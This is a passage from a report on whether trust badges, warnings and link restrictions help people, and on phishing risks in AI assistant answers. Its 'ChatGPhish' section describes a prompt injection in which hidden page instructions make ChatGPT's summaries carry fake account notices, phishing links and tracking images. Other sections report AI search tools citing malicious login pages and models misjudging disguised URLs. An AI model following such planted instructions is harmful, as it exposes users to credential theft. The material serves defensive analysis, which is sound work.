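No participant withheld a password because the padlock was missing, but a few customers in the wider population might. When none of *n* people in a sample do something, the true share who would do it is probably below about 3/*n*, which is about 11% for the 27 participants who used their own accounts.

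The missing picture should have been easier to spot, since customers had chosen it themselves and the bank had repeatedly told them to look for it. But the researchers had replaced it with a notice saying that the bank was upgrading the feature. A real attacker could do the same, so the test was fair. *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images*, a later study, found that paying people more, reminding them about security or letting them get used to the picture made no difference to how well it worked.

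The warning stopped far more people than the missing badges did, especially among those using their own accounts. Everyone saw the three changes in the same order, so the first two may have made people more suspicious by the time they reached the warning. The warning's form probably mattered too. In the earlier study by Dhamija and colleagues, 15 of 22 people dismissed a small pop-up warning without reading it, and the pop-up's default choice was to continue. The full-page warning replaced the login page and recommended leaving.

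One participant ignored even the full-page warning, a better signal, because the login page showed the right picture. The bank had introduced the picture to protect its customers.

### Two weeks without the company name

These laboratory studies were small, and browsers had changed by the time Thompson and colleagues at Google studied the company name shown in the address bar. In January 2019, they hid the name from 1% of users of Chrome's standard version for two weeks and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group included millions of Chrome installations. To the first group, a bank's real website looked the same as a perfect copy made by someone without the bank's EV certificate.

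| Behavior on sites with EV certificates | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Page visits in which people submitted a form | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Credit card suggestions that people accepted | 55.5% | 55.9% |
| Page visits that ended with closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Page visits in which people opened the site information panel | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. The 95% interval for the change in form submissions runs from −0.30 to +0.37 percentage points, so hiding the name deterred very few people, if any, from sending their details.

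People opened the information panel about twelve times as often when the name was visible, since clicking the name opened it, but they did not use the panel's functions much more. They may have clicked out of curiosity or by accident. A badge can therefore attract clicks without affecting decisions. Similarly, a click on a citation marker may not mean that the reader checked the source.

Thompson and colleagues found a possible exception among the 20 most visited sites with EV certificates. On one site, people who could not see the name made 14.3 visits on average, compared with 18.6 for those who could, and the difference remained significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. Four more sites had declines that were significant only before the correction, when chance alone would produce about one significant difference among 20 sites. The visit counts were not adjusted for how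 much each group browsed overall, so a slightly more active comparison group could explain several of the declines. The declines are still a reason not to conclude that the name had no effect on any site.

The researchers then tested whether people would notice a wrong company badge. A security researcher had shown that the risk was real by registering a company called "Stripe, Inc." in a different state from the well-known payments company and getting an EV certificate for it. In a survey, 592 Americans saw a PayPal login page and 650 Britons saw an HSBC bank login page. Some pages had a company badge with the country code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil. The foreign codes did not significantly change how comfortable people felt logging in. At most 8% of any group mentioned that the code looked strange, and one person who noticed the Mexican code decided that it seemed legitimate.

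### Why browsers removed the name

Apple's Safari stopped showing the company name in 2018 but still colored the addresses of these sites green. Chrome and Firefox were due to make the change in September and October 2019, according to Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals*. Both kept the information in a panel that users could open from the address bar.

Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, explained that people did not become more cautious when the company name was missing. The name also took up space and could be confusing. Chrome's developers acknowledged that no single study proved the badge useless or impossible to improve, and relied on the research as a whole. For Firefox, Hofmann (2019) gave similar reasons in *Intent to Ship* and added that the problem of duplicate company names had still not been fixed 18 months after it was demonstrated.

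The certificate industry objected in the PKI Consortium's *Why Are You Removing Website Identity, Google and Mozilla?* (2019), which argues that people cannot protect their privacy without knowing who is asking for their passwords and card numbers. The industry sells these certificates, but the argument has some merit. Google's experiment showed that people did not use the name to protect themselves, but a website's identity could still matter because a browser or security program could use it without relying on anyone to notice a badge.

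### How the padlock lost its value

Even people who noticed the padlock learned less and less from it as phishing sites adopted HTTPS. In late 2016, fewer than 3% of phishing sites used HTTPS, according to a security expert quoted in APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2017*. A year later, almost a quarter of 54,631 phishing sites used it. By 2023, nearly all phishing sites did, according to the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023).

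The following formula shows how much a badge should change a careful person's mind:

odds that a site is genuine, given the badge = odds before seeing it × (share of genuine sites with the badge / share of fake sites with the badge)

Suppose half of all genuine sites had a padlock in both 2016 and 2017. A padlock would then have multiplied the odds that a site was genuine by about 17 in 2016 (0.5 / 0.03), but by only 2 in 2017 (0.5 / 0.25). Once nearly all sites, genuine and fake, have a padlock, it multiplies the odds by about 1. It still correctly shows that the connection is encrypted, but gives almost no information about whether the site is genuine.

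Google announced in May 2023 that Chrome would replace the padlock that September with a "tune" icon, a common symbol for settings. By then, more than 95% of pages in Chrome on Windows loaded over HTTPS, while in 2013 only 14% of the million most popular sites supported it. Google wanted security to be the normal, unmarked state, and it kept the warning for unencrypted pages. In an earlier trial of a neutral icon, users opened the site's settings more often and showed no sign of confusion, according to the Chromium Blog.

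Google's survey had suggested the change might unsettle some shoppers. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues showed each person a page from an unfamiliar online shop, with a padlock, a tune icon or no icon. They asked people to judge the shop's security, explain their judgment, and say whether they would probably continue with an order. The figure marked "about" isn't given in the survey but can be inferred from the others.

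| Icon | Would continue | Of those who mentioned the padlock or its absence | Of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% | 89% | 63% |
| Tune icon | 53% | 21% | about 63% |
| No icon | 50% | 17% | 61% |

Nearly all of the effect came from people who mentioned the padlock. They made up 44% of participants when it was present and about a quarter when it was missing. Everyone else was about equally willing to order in all three versions. Some people may have disliked the shop for other reasons and mentioned the missing padlock to justify their answer. Asking about security makes people look for signs of it, which may be why many more people reacted here than in the banking experiment.

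Respondents then saw the browser's information panel, which included a message that the connection was secure. Among those who had mentioned the missing padlock, the share willing to order rose to 78%. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues present this as evidence that a panel with text can reassure people. But the panel gave no information about whether the shop was honest, so the text may have misled people in the same way as the icon.

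### Ratings of news sites

Unlike the browser badges, NewsGuard rates the quality of news sites. Its journalists score each site out of 100 on nine criteria, such as whether it corrects its errors and discloses who owns it. A browser extension shows the rating as a shield beside links in search results and social media feeds. In 2020, the shield was green for sites with at least 60 points and red for sites with fewer.

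In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) tested these shields in everyday browsing. They asked a randomly chosen group of Americans to install the extension, surveyed 3,337 people, and had browsing records for 968 of them. After three weeks, they detected no average change in how much news people read from unreliable sites. The shields also did not reduce belief in popular false claims about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even small effects on those beliefs.

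The heaviest readers of unreliable news were a possible exception. The quality of their news improved meaningfully, although the researchers call this evidence only suggestive. An average can easily hide such an effect. Suppose that sites with a red shield account for two of every 100 news pages a typical person opens, and 40 of every 100 for a heavy reader. If both skip a quarter of those pages because of the shields, the typical person avoids half a page in every 100 and the heavy reader avoids ten.

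The shields may have had no effect on beliefs because people may have heard false claims from a friend or on television, where there are no shields. A shield also rates a whole site, so it cannot show whether a particular article is right, since good newspapers make mistakes and poorly rated sites report many things correctly.

### Publisher logos and verified ticks

A publisher's logo identifies a source but leaves readers to judge its quality. In survey experiments with nearly 7,000 Americans, making the publisher more visible, for example with a banner showing its logo, did little to help people tell true headlines from false ones (Dias, Pennycook and Rand, 2020, *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*).

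In the experiment by Nadarevic and colleagues described earlier, a well-known news organization's name did raise belief in a headline. The results may differ because Nadarevic and colleagues chose the sources themselves, while Dias and colleagues showed headlines with their real publishers. A headline from an unreliable site often looks doubtful already, so the logo adds little. A name has more influence when it doesn't fit the headline, as when a respected newspaper's name appears above an implausible claim.

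AI answers can create this kind of mismatch by citing a respected publisher for a claim it never made. The publisher's name may make readers more likely to believe a claim they would otherwise have doubted. Evidence that logos make little difference beside real headlines therefore offers little reassurance about incorrect citations.

Verified ticks on social media certify who runs an account. In *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?*, Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues (2019) showed posts from unfamiliar Twitter accounts to 748 people in one study and 2,041 in another. The tick had no significant effect on whether people would share a post or act on it, and most could distinguish an authentic account from a credible one. They apparently understood the tick better than Google's survey respondents understood the padlock, perhaps because people know that a real person can be wrong.

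A badge's meaning can also change while its appearance stays the same. Twitter's blue tick once meant a confirmed identity, but after the company, now called X, began selling it to subscribers, it came to mean mainly a paid subscription.

### Badges on the sources of AI answers

A reader of an AI answer may want to know who published the cited page, whether that publisher is generally reliable, and whether the page supports the statement. Each of these would need its own badge. A badge labeled only "verified source" could mean any of the three, and readers may assume the page supports the statement even when the developer has checked only who published it.

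The site icons that many assistants show beside citations give the weakest assurance. They normally come from the websites themselves, and a fake site can copy a real one's icon. An application can prevent this by keeping its own icon for each publisher it recognizes and showing it only when the link opens that publisher's domain. Even then, the icon only helps readers recognize the publisher. The source icons tested in *When Should I Trust This?*, described earlier, made no significant difference to trust, though none of them indicated that anyone had verified the source.

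Publisher names take no effort to read and are more useful to readers who know the publisher. A quality rating might help people who would otherwise rely on very poor sources, as it may have done for heavy users of unreliable news. But it would help little in an answer that cites only reputable sites. If citations that support a statement and citations that don't are equally likely to come from highly rated publishers, the rating is as uninformative as the padlock was in 2023 and doesn't change the odds that the cited page supports the statement.

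A badge for citation support would have to be based on comparing the statement with the cited page. Suppose that 110 of every 1,000 citations don't support their statements, roughly the share of unsupported claims that Xu and colleagues found in Google's AI Overviews. Suppose also, using invented rates, that an automatic checker gives a green tick to 90% of the supporting citations and mistakenly to 20% of the others.

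| | Supports the statement | Does not support it | Share that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All citations | 890 | 110 | 89% |
| With a tick | 801 | 22 | 97% |
| Without a tick | 89 | 88 | 50% |

A tick raises the chance that a citation is sound from 89% to 97%, which should hardly change what a reader does. A missing tick lowers it to 50%, which is a good reason to open the page. Missing ticks are therefore more informative, but the browser studies suggest that people will overlook them.

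The application could leave the 823 approved citations unmarked and place a warning beside the other 177, which would put the same information where people will see it. Thompson and colleagues similarly recommend that browsers actively warn users when something looks wrong, instead of quietly showing that everything is fine. A warning beside a citation need not block the whole answer, but it should be specific, for example "The linked page does not seem to mention this figure."

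People seem to respond to warnings in AI answers, such as the red marks in the chatbot experiment by Law and colleagues and the orange highlighting in the MIT experiment. But half of the warnings in the table would be false alarms, and people who open several pages and find nothing wrong may start to ignore the warnings, as many did with browser pop-ups. Readers might also assume that every unmarked citation is correct, although 22 of the 823 are not.

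Readers must also be able to tell who placed a mark. A browser draws its padlock outside the web page, but some people still trusted copies of the padlock inside the page. The boundary is even less clear in a chatbot, because the model can write a tick or the words "verified source" in its answer. A developer who uses such marks should display them where the model cannot write, and remove any imitations from the model's text.

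## Wrong and planted links in chatbot answers

A fake "verified" tick does the most damage beside a link to a harmful site. Such a link can get into an answer by mistake, when a model invents an address or a search returns a criminal's page. Someone can also plant one by publishing text that the assistant reads and repeats. Researchers have demonstrated both, but know much less about how often people follow these links.

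### Login addresses from memory

In 2025 the security company Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, including banks, shops and utilities. The questions were ordinary, such as a request from someone who had lost a bookmark. The answers contained 131 different hostnames (the part of a web address that names the site), which belonged to only 97 domains. One domain can have many hostnames because, as *ClaimMirage* (2026) explains, whoever registers example.com can also create help.example.com.

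*Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (Rashid, 2025) reports that 64 of the 97 domains (66%) belonged to the right brand, 28 (29%) were unregistered or inactive, and five (5%) belonged to unrelated businesses. Wrong domains were more common for smaller banks and credit unions than for global companies, perhaps because the smaller institutions appear less often in training data.

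Netcraft counted each address once, however many answers contained it, so its figures don't support Rashid's conclusion that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own. Suppose 20 people ask for a bank's login page, 18 get the right address, and the other two each get a different wrong one. Two thirds of the distinct addresses are wrong, but only a tenth of the people get a wrong one.

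None of the 97 domains was hosting a phishing page, a page that imitates a trusted site to collect passwords. But a criminal could register an unused domain and wait for visitors. This would work only if models kept giving the same wrong address, and Netcraft did not publish how often they did. Rashid argues that brands can't protect themselves by registering every such domain first, because models will always invent new ones. That unpredictability would also make it harder for a criminal to choose which domain to register.

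Outside this test, Netcraft also found that Perplexity, when asked for the Wells Fargo login page, put a live phishing copy of the bank's site first and the real site further down. A security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Models Mislead Users on Login URLs* called this the most concerning finding. The copy was hosted on Google Sites, a free service for publishing web pages. Fox News blamed abuse of that service and poor vetting of search results, not Perplexity's model. A hover card with the page's domain would have shown Google's name, which might have reassured people.

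Netcraft sells services that detect fake sites and get them taken down, so it benefits when brands worry about this problem.

### Live phishing pages in search results

Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* describes a different test, which the company ran in June 2026. It asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and retailers. The 2,905 answers contained 20,706 links. Roughly 58 links (0.28%) were malicious, and they appeared in roughly 49 answers (1.7%).

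The average answer had seven links, so a harmful one usually appeared among several others. But it could still be the most prominent. One Copilot answer began with a link to a fake Wells Fargo login page, whose address left the "s" out of "Wells" and added "ss" at the end. A question about the official website of the retailer Kohl's produced a link to a fake shop. Perplexity returned the most malicious links.

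The 34% and 1.7% figures measure different things, so they don't show that the problem shrank in a year. The first is a share of distinct domains, none of them malicious at the time, and the second is a share of answers with a link to a live attack. The products also differed, since the 2025 models answered without searching the web. Netcraft gives no figure for ordinary search engines, which sometimes return phishing pages too, so we can't tell whether asking an assistant is riskier than searching.

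Some of these pages may have been planted in the answers. Netcraft cites a Fudan University study in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of attacks based on traditional search spam. But techniques designed for AI search doubled the rate at which manipulated content got into answers.

#### An independent test of seven products

The best independent evidence is older and comes from *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines* (2025), for which Luo, Peng and colleagues tested seven AI search products in late 2024. They started with 100 websites known to be harmful, including phishing, malware, piracy and gambling sites. For each site, they ran two searches, one with five keywords describing it and one with a full question built from those keywords.

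The table shows how many of the 100 searches produced an answer that cited a harmful site. "Warned" means the answer warned about the site or identified the legitimate one.

| Product | Keywords, not warned | Keywords, warned | Question, not warned | Question, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Search | 12 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Copilot | 14 | 12 | 11 | 6 |
| Doubao | 10 | 21 | 18 | 5 |
| Grok | 41 | 7 | 44 | 4 |
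| Kimi | 32 | 4 | 40 | 6 |
| Perplexity Pro | 26 | 9 | 18 | 15 |
| TextCortex | 34 | 6 | 29 | 2 |
| All seven (of 700) | 169 | 68 | 165 | 42 |

These rates are far higher than a typical user would encounter, because the searches were designed around harmful sites. The differences between products are more informative. Grok cited a harmful site without warning more than three times as often as ChatGPT Search in response to keywords, and almost nine times as often in response to questions. All seven products have changed since, so the ranking may no longer hold.

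Luo and colleagues conclude that full questions are generally safer than keywords. That was true for ChatGPT Search, but the total number of answers with a harmful link and no warning barely changed, from 169 with keywords to 165 with full questions. Most of the improvement was in answers that already included a warning.

Warnings also tended to disappear when the researchers entered a site's address as the whole query. Perplexity Pro had cited nine of the tested addresses with a warning, but it returned all nine without one in this test. Doubao dropped its warnings for 19 of 22. Someone who pastes in a suspicious link to check it may therefore get less protection than someone who never saw the link.

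#### Addresses inside code

Programmers can reach a harmful site without clicking on anything, because the code an assistant writes may contain the address. In *Scam2Prompt* (2025), language models wrote programs in response to requests composed by other models, and 4.2% of the programs contained a malicious address. Luo and colleagues mention a developer who lost about $2,500 in November 2024 after using code from ChatGPT Search that sent his private key to a fake cryptocurrency service. A hover card or a warning on links would not have helped him.

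### Planted links and ChatGPhish

In May 2026, the security company Permiso disclosed a way to deliberately plant links in ChatGPT's answers. *ChatGPhish* describes web pages that contain hidden instructions for the assistant. When a user asked ChatGPT to summarize such a page, the answer began with a genuine summary, then continued with a notice that a new device had been added to the user's account and a clickable link. The notice and link came from whoever had written the hidden instructions, but they looked like the rest of ChatGPT's answer.

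Permiso demonstrated this with a project page on the code-sharing site GitHub and with an ordinary web page. It used Firefox's option to summarize a page with ChatGPT, but says the flaw was not in Firefox. The same technique could add images to the answer, which ChatGPT loaded automatically. This showed the image's owner the user's internet address and the time of the answer. An image could also be a QR code, which people scan with a phone, so they never see the destination on the computer, where they might have checked it.

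Permiso reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April. OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce it from the details provided. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May, which OpenAI first classified as not applicable and then as a duplicate of an earlier report. The duplicate label suggests that someone else had already told OpenAI about the issue, but it does not show whether OpenAI considered it serious. Two days after the disclosure, eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* inferred from this timeline that OpenAI had not yet fixed the problem. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether it has fixed it since.

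Permiso, which also sells security products, demonstrated the attack on its own test pages. It did not report any victims or test whether users would believe the notice.

#### Losing the cue to a link's origin

People judge a link partly by where they find it. A notice about a ChatGPT account would look odd on a stranger's web page, because the stranger has no access to anyone's account. The same notice looks plausible in ChatGPT's own window, where it appears in the assistant's usual layout and tone. A planted link can therefore mislead people about who is offering it even if it shows its real destination, which a forged preview card would hide.

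The formula for when a check is worthwhile, *p* × *q* × *L* > *k*, shows how this could change behavior. Suppose a careful reader thinks that 2% of links on unfamiliar pages are harmful, but only 0.1% of links from the assistant. A stolen password would cost her $400. Looking up the official address separately would expose a fake 90% of the time and take a minute, which she values at 50 cents. The expected benefit of checking is

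0.02 × 0.9 × $400 = $7.20 for a link she attributes to the page

0.001 × 0.9 × $400 = $0.36 for a link she attributes to the assistant

She would check the first link but not the second, even if they were the same link. The numbers are hypothetical, but even a careful person could make this choice if she were wrong about where the link came from.

An ordinary citation marker at least shows readers that something comes from outside the assistant, but according to Permiso, the planted links had no label showing their origin. An application could add a label such as "link from the page you summarized", because it has the text of that page and can check whether a link's address appears there. This would restore some of the missing context. Like a source badge, the label would have to appear where the model cannot write.

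#### Harmful content at a genuine address

Achatbot page can be malicious even when it is at the assistant's genuine web address. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people into installing malware* (Keverenge, 2026) describes an October 2026 attack in which researchers at the security company Huntress found a malicious chatbot called "Plus 5.6" on the ChatGPT website. Attackers had built it with a feature that lets users create their own versions of ChatGPT, and had chosen a name that sounded like an official model. The chatbot sent people to a fake security check that tricked them into running a command on their computers. The command could install software with access to their files, screen and webcam.

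Some victims may have arrived through a sponsored Google result for "ChatGPT", according to The News International's *Report reveals fake ChatGPT model hiding malware* (2026). Anyone who checked the address at that point would have seen OpenAI's real domain. As with the phishing page on Google Sites, the domain showed which company hosted the page but not who wrote it.

### Asking users to approve a link

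OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* describes one defense. The ChatGPT app asks users to approve certain links before it opens them. It does this for every link to a website that has asked OpenAI not to catalog it. For other sites, ChatGPT decides whether to ask based on what OpenAI has learned from scanning the web.

The main concern is that a link can carry information about the user. In OpenAI's example, someone in London asks where to find cars for sale nearby, and ChatGPT gives a link with "London" in the address. If the user opens it, the car site learns where they live. A third party could plant instructions that make ChatGPT put something more sensitive in a link, so the app asks the user to approve the information the link contains.

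This is a reasonable defense against leaking data, but it was not designed to detect fake login pages. A phishing page can allow cataloging, and its address doesn't have to contain anything about the user. A legitimate site that has opted out of cataloging triggers a request for approval every time, and people may come to approve these requests automatically, much as they dismissed browser pop-ups. The procedure covers links that people open, but the images in Permiso's demonstration loaded without a click.

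OpenAI advises users to check where a link goes and make sure they trust the site. Its examples of trustworthy addresses include ChatGPT's own address, where the attackers had put "Plus 5.6".

Some of the products Luo and colleagues tested instead added a warning to the answer itself or pointed to the official site, which is closer to what someone looking for a login page needs. But this was unreliable, since every product also cited harmful sites without a warning.

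### Checking addresses automatically

An application could check links before displaying them, as a security executive quoted by Infosecurity Magazine recommends. Luo and colleagues built a system that did this with a language model and a separate program that detects malicious addresses. It dealt with about 83% of the answers that cited harmful sites without warning, but it labeled 34% of harmless addresses as malicious.

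With that error rate, the system would be unworkable in everyday use. Suppose it checked 10,000 links, 28 of them harmful, as in Netcraft's 2026 test, and caught 83% of the harmful ones. It would flag about 23 harmful links and 3,400 harmless ones, so only about one warning in 150 would be right. For even half of the warnings to be right, it could flag no more than about one harmless link in 430.

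Asking the assistant's own model to judge an address is risky too. *MalURLBench* (2026) tested 12 popular language models with 61,845 disguised malicious addresses and found that the disguises often worked. The disguises changed the parts of an address that a site's owner can choose freely. For example, a thief who registered login-help.example could create harbortown-library.login-help.example, which starts with the library's name but is controlled by the thief.

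Login pages allow a simpler check, because each brand has only a few official domains. An application could keep a list of these domains and compare the registered part of each address with it. This would have stopped both fake Wells Fargo pages, including the one on Google Sites, since neither was on a domain that belongs to the bank. The check would protect customers of small banks, who got the worst answers in Netcraft's first test, only if someone kept the list complete.

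### What users notice

The chance that someone loses a password through a harmful link is

*P*(link appears) × *P*(user opens it) × *P*(user enters the password)

Netcraft's 2026 test gives an estimate of 1.7% for the first term on login questions. Nobody has measured the other two for assistants. Rashid writes that users are far more likely to click when an assistant presents a link confidently, but offers no data on users.

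These unknown terms greatly affect the risk. Suppose half the people who open a fake page enter their password. If people choose at random among seven links, about one login question in 800 ends with a stolen password. If the harmful link is always first and everyone opens the first link, the figure is one in 120. The low click rates in Google's AI Overviews are not very reassuring here, because someone who asks for a login page usually intends to open it.

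The closest user study is *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Its 303 participants each completed three of nine everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering a question with cited information. They used an AI assistant that the researchers had manipulated. In the web search task, for example, a fake citation contained instructions that disabled one of the assistant's tools.

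Participants got one of three kinds of warning. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether anything about the assistant's output had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" answers as noticing.

| Warning | Noticed something unusual | Described the attack correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| Reminder beside every answer | 20.0% | not stated |
| Alert that interrupted the task | 25.0% | 17.2% |

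In the web search task, the share of people who noticed something rose from 9.8% with the opening notice to 50% with the alert. Li and colleagues attribute this increase to how easily people could check a search result. When people compared travel options, which takes more work to check, the share rose only from 7.9% to 15%.

The alert appeared when the assistant's output was suspicious, so some participants may have said they noticed something only because they had seen the alert. The share who could describe the attack is a better measure, and it also rose. But the groups were small, and the paper reports their sizes inconsistently. If the figures in its results are right, only about 20 people saw the alert in each task, and the 50% represents ten people.

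People who saw reminders or alerts but missed the attack often reported trusting the assistant more afterwards. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Warnings on some links could therefore make people less careful with the rest.

Li and colleagues argue that people are more vulnerable to a manipulated assistant than to a phishing email. People have reason to be suspicious of an email that arrives uninvited, whereas they have asked the assistant for help. Mail systems can also filter messages and delay or disable links. The argument is plausible, but the study had no group that received the same deception by email, and it did not measure whether anyone opened a harmful link.

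A direct test would send people a link to a harmless imitation of a login page, either by email or in an assistant's answer, and count how many open it and try to log in. A third group could get the link in an answer with a label that identifies its source as a summarized web page. Comparing the two assistant groups would show how much protection people lose when they can't see where a link came from.

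## Links slowed down, disabled or written as plain text

An application that can't identify harmful links can make all links harder to open. It can delay the click, require readers to confirm it, or show a plain-text link, which is a full web address that readers can't click. In email experiments, obstacles like these stopped many people from opening phishing links, and sometimes genuine ones.

The same effect would be a drawback for citations, because readers often have to open a source to find out that it doesn't support the answer. The email evidence suggests that plain-text sources would make people check AI answers less often, but we can't estimate from it how much less.

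### Singapore's banks remove their links

Fraudsters in Singapore sent fake alerts that appeared to come from the official text-message channel of the bank OCBC. At least 469 customers lost at least S$8.5 million, Malay Mail (2022) reported, or about S$18,000 each. On 19 January 2022 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, and the Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS) responded with new rules. MAS and ABS (2022) said that within two weeks banks would:

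- remove clickable links from emails and texts to retail customers
- notify customers of transfers above a default threshold of S$100 or less
- wait at least 12 hours before activating a new soft token, which is a digital security key on a phone
- alert customers at their existing number or email address when someone asks to change it
- add safeguards, such as a cooling-off period, before making key account changes
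- give dedicated teams the job of handling reports of possible fraud
- send more frequent warnings about scams

Because these measures arrived together, later fraud figures can't show what removing the links achieved. Losses could fall because the 12-hour wait gave victims time to call the bank, even if just as many people opened fake links. Individual banks also made other changes. DBS (2022) announced that it would stop sending non-essential texts from 21 January. News of the fraud probably made customers more careful. To isolate the effect of removing links, a bank would have had to keep them for a randomly chosen group of customers, which would have been hard to justify during a wave of fraud.

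Removing links from a bank's own messages doesn't stop fraudsters from sending links. It can only help customers recognize fraud, by making a link stronger evidence of it. Suppose 30% of genuine messages and 90% of fake ones contain a link. By the formula given earlier for badges, a link then cuts the odds that a message is genuine to a third of what they were. If banks stop sending links, a link cuts those odds to zero, which makes it proof of fraud. The warning sign is also something customers can see, whereas with the browser padlock they had to notice that something was missing.

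A rule against links helps people spot fake messages only if they know the rule. According to OCBC's *Media Statement on anti-scam security measures* (2022), the bank had never put links in texts about banking transactions, so customers who knew this could have recognized a fake transaction alert by its link. But OCBC's marketing messages contained clickable links until 11 January, which may have taught customers to expect links from the bank.

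An AI application has more control over the links its users see than a bank does. OCBC could not disable links in fraudsters' text messages, but an AI application displays every link in its answers, including any that someone has planted. If it showed them all as plain text, the planted links would stop working as well.

### Warnings that replace the link

In *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is*, Petelka, Zou and Schaub (2019) tested what happens when an email program disables a suspicious link. They asked 701 people to check whether the links in ten emails worked. Three of the emails contained a phishing link. One group saw no warnings, and the others saw a warning, in one of six designs, that the website or email was fake. The warnings inside the email showed the link's real address.

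In two of the designs, the original link stopped working. People who wanted to continue had to click the address inside the warning.

| Warning | Phishing links opened |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| Banner above the email | 44.0% |
| Beside the link, always visible | 33.7% |
| Beside the link, on hover | 30.4% |
| Beside the link, always visible, original link disabled | 15.6% |
| Full page in the browser, after the click | 11.8% |
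| Beside the link, on hover, original link disabled | 8.7% |

Disabling the original link reduced the average for warnings beside the link from about 32% to 12%. The warnings' wording and position stayed the same, so the reduction came from the disabled link. People who continued had to click the address itself, which probably made more of them read it.

The task may have exaggerated the effect. Participants had to report whether links worked, and it seems they could do that as soon as a click did nothing. Petelka and colleagues similarly say that the browser warning may have given people all the information they needed. Someone who wants to track a parcel or pay a bill has more reason to keep trying to reach the page.

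Some participants got around the restriction by copying a link and opening it in another window. The researchers recorded every request that reached the phishing sites, so they included these visits, which they would have missed by counting only clicks in the email.

All the warnings in this experiment were correct, so it could not show whether a disabled link also keeps people away from safe pages. A follow-up tested this.

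### Delays and false alarms

*Restricting the Link*, by Petelka, Berens and colleagues, compared disabled links with delayed ones. The study gave 1,320 people a task with 15 emails. Three emails contained a phishing link with a warning, and a fourth contained a harmless link with a warning. Some people could click the original link at once, some had to wait two to five seconds, and others could not use it at all.

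People without warnings opened 87.5% of the phishing links. The table shows the rates for people with warnings. The figures marked "about" are estimates based on the published averages, and they assume the groups were the same size, which was nearly true.

| | Original link works | Original link disabled |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | about 59% | about 42% |
| Delay of two to five seconds | about 47% | 37.5% |

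Disabling the link helped more than delaying it, and adding a delay to a disabled link helped only a little. In the main test, two-second and five-second delays did not differ significantly. People did not rate disabled or delayed links as significantly more intrusive than ordinary warnings, which suggests that a product could use either without annoying people much.

Disabling the original link or adding a delay made people open fewer links, both phishing and harmless, but did not help them tell the two apart. When the link was disabled, people opened 38.5% of the phishing links and 32.8% of the harmless links with a warning. With a delay, they opened 42.2% and 41.4%.

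The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the harmless link always came after the three phishing links, when people had already seen several warnings. But the phishing links led to the real companies' websites, and 131 participants mentioned trusting the warnings less or clicking through later ones as a result. That should have made people more willing to open the harmless link.

#### A tooltip with a three-second wait

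The browser extension TORPEDO applies delays more selectively. When the pointer rests on a link in an email, a tooltip shows the real address and highlights the most important part. If the site is popular or the user has visited it at least twice, the extension classes the risk as low. If the site is unfamiliar, it disables the link for three seconds and prompts the user to check the address.

*Better Together* (Berens, Schaub and colleagues, 2024) tested TORPEDO with 409 people. TORPEDO helped people distinguish phishing emails from genuine ones better than a five-minute training video did, and the two together worked best. In an earlier evaluation, people with TORPEDO detected 85% of phishing emails, compared with 43% for people who saw a link's address only in the bar at the bottom of the window.

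The delay can't explain that earlier improvement, because participants judged screenshots in which the tooltip was already open. They also had a diagram explaining how to read an address. Most of the benefit must have come from putting the address where people were looking and explaining which part mattered.

Berens and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Mossano and colleagues replaced the text of every link in an email with the domain it opened. This worked better than showing the address at the bottom of the window. An AI application could likewise replace its citation markers with domains that readers can still click.

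### Typing the address yourself

A reader has to copy or type a plain-text link to open it. *URL Inspection Tasks* (Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2025) tested something similar with 2,673 people in the United States, Germany and Japan. Participants played an office worker who had 15 minutes to deal with 14 emails, three of them phishing. They could open the link in an email or report the email as suspicious.

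Some participants could open links directly. Others first had to confirm the address on a separate page, much as ChatGPT's app asks users to approve certain links. A third group had to drag pieces of the address into place. For each link, the remaining participants had to pick the site's domain from a list, highlight it or type it. If they gave the wrong domain, they saw a notice about the mismatch before they could continue. The table gives the results for the 1,573 American participants.

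| Step before the page opens | Phishing links opened | Genuine links opened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 90.6% |
| Confirm the address | 57.2% | 87.9% |
| Drag the address into place | 61.0% | 89.4% |
| Pick, highlight or type the domain | 35.0% | 82.1% |

The tasks in the last row widened the gap between genuine and phishing links from 16 percentage points to 47. The disabled links in the follow-up by Petelka, Berens and colleagues had no similar effect. The tasks probably worked better because they made people state where they thought they were going, so the program could warn them if they were wrong. Dragging the pieces into place took nearly as long as some of the other tasks, but it could not reveal a misunderstanding and worked much less well.

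Typing worked especially well against misspelled domains, such as "mircosoft" for "microsoft". It reduced the share of these links that people opened from 79.2% to 17.1%. People tended to type the correct spelling without seeing the error, and the notice then showed them the difference. Typing helped less when the fake domain added a word after a company's name, as in example-login.com. People still opened 42.9% of these links, perhaps because they didn't know which domain the company used.

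A plain-text link would offer only some of this protection. A reader who types out a misspelled address may happen to correct it from habit and reach the genuine site. A reader who pastes it will reach the fake one, so Lain and colleagues say their typing task would need to block pasting. A plain-text link also doesn't alert readers when they have misunderstood it.

#### What the extra step costs

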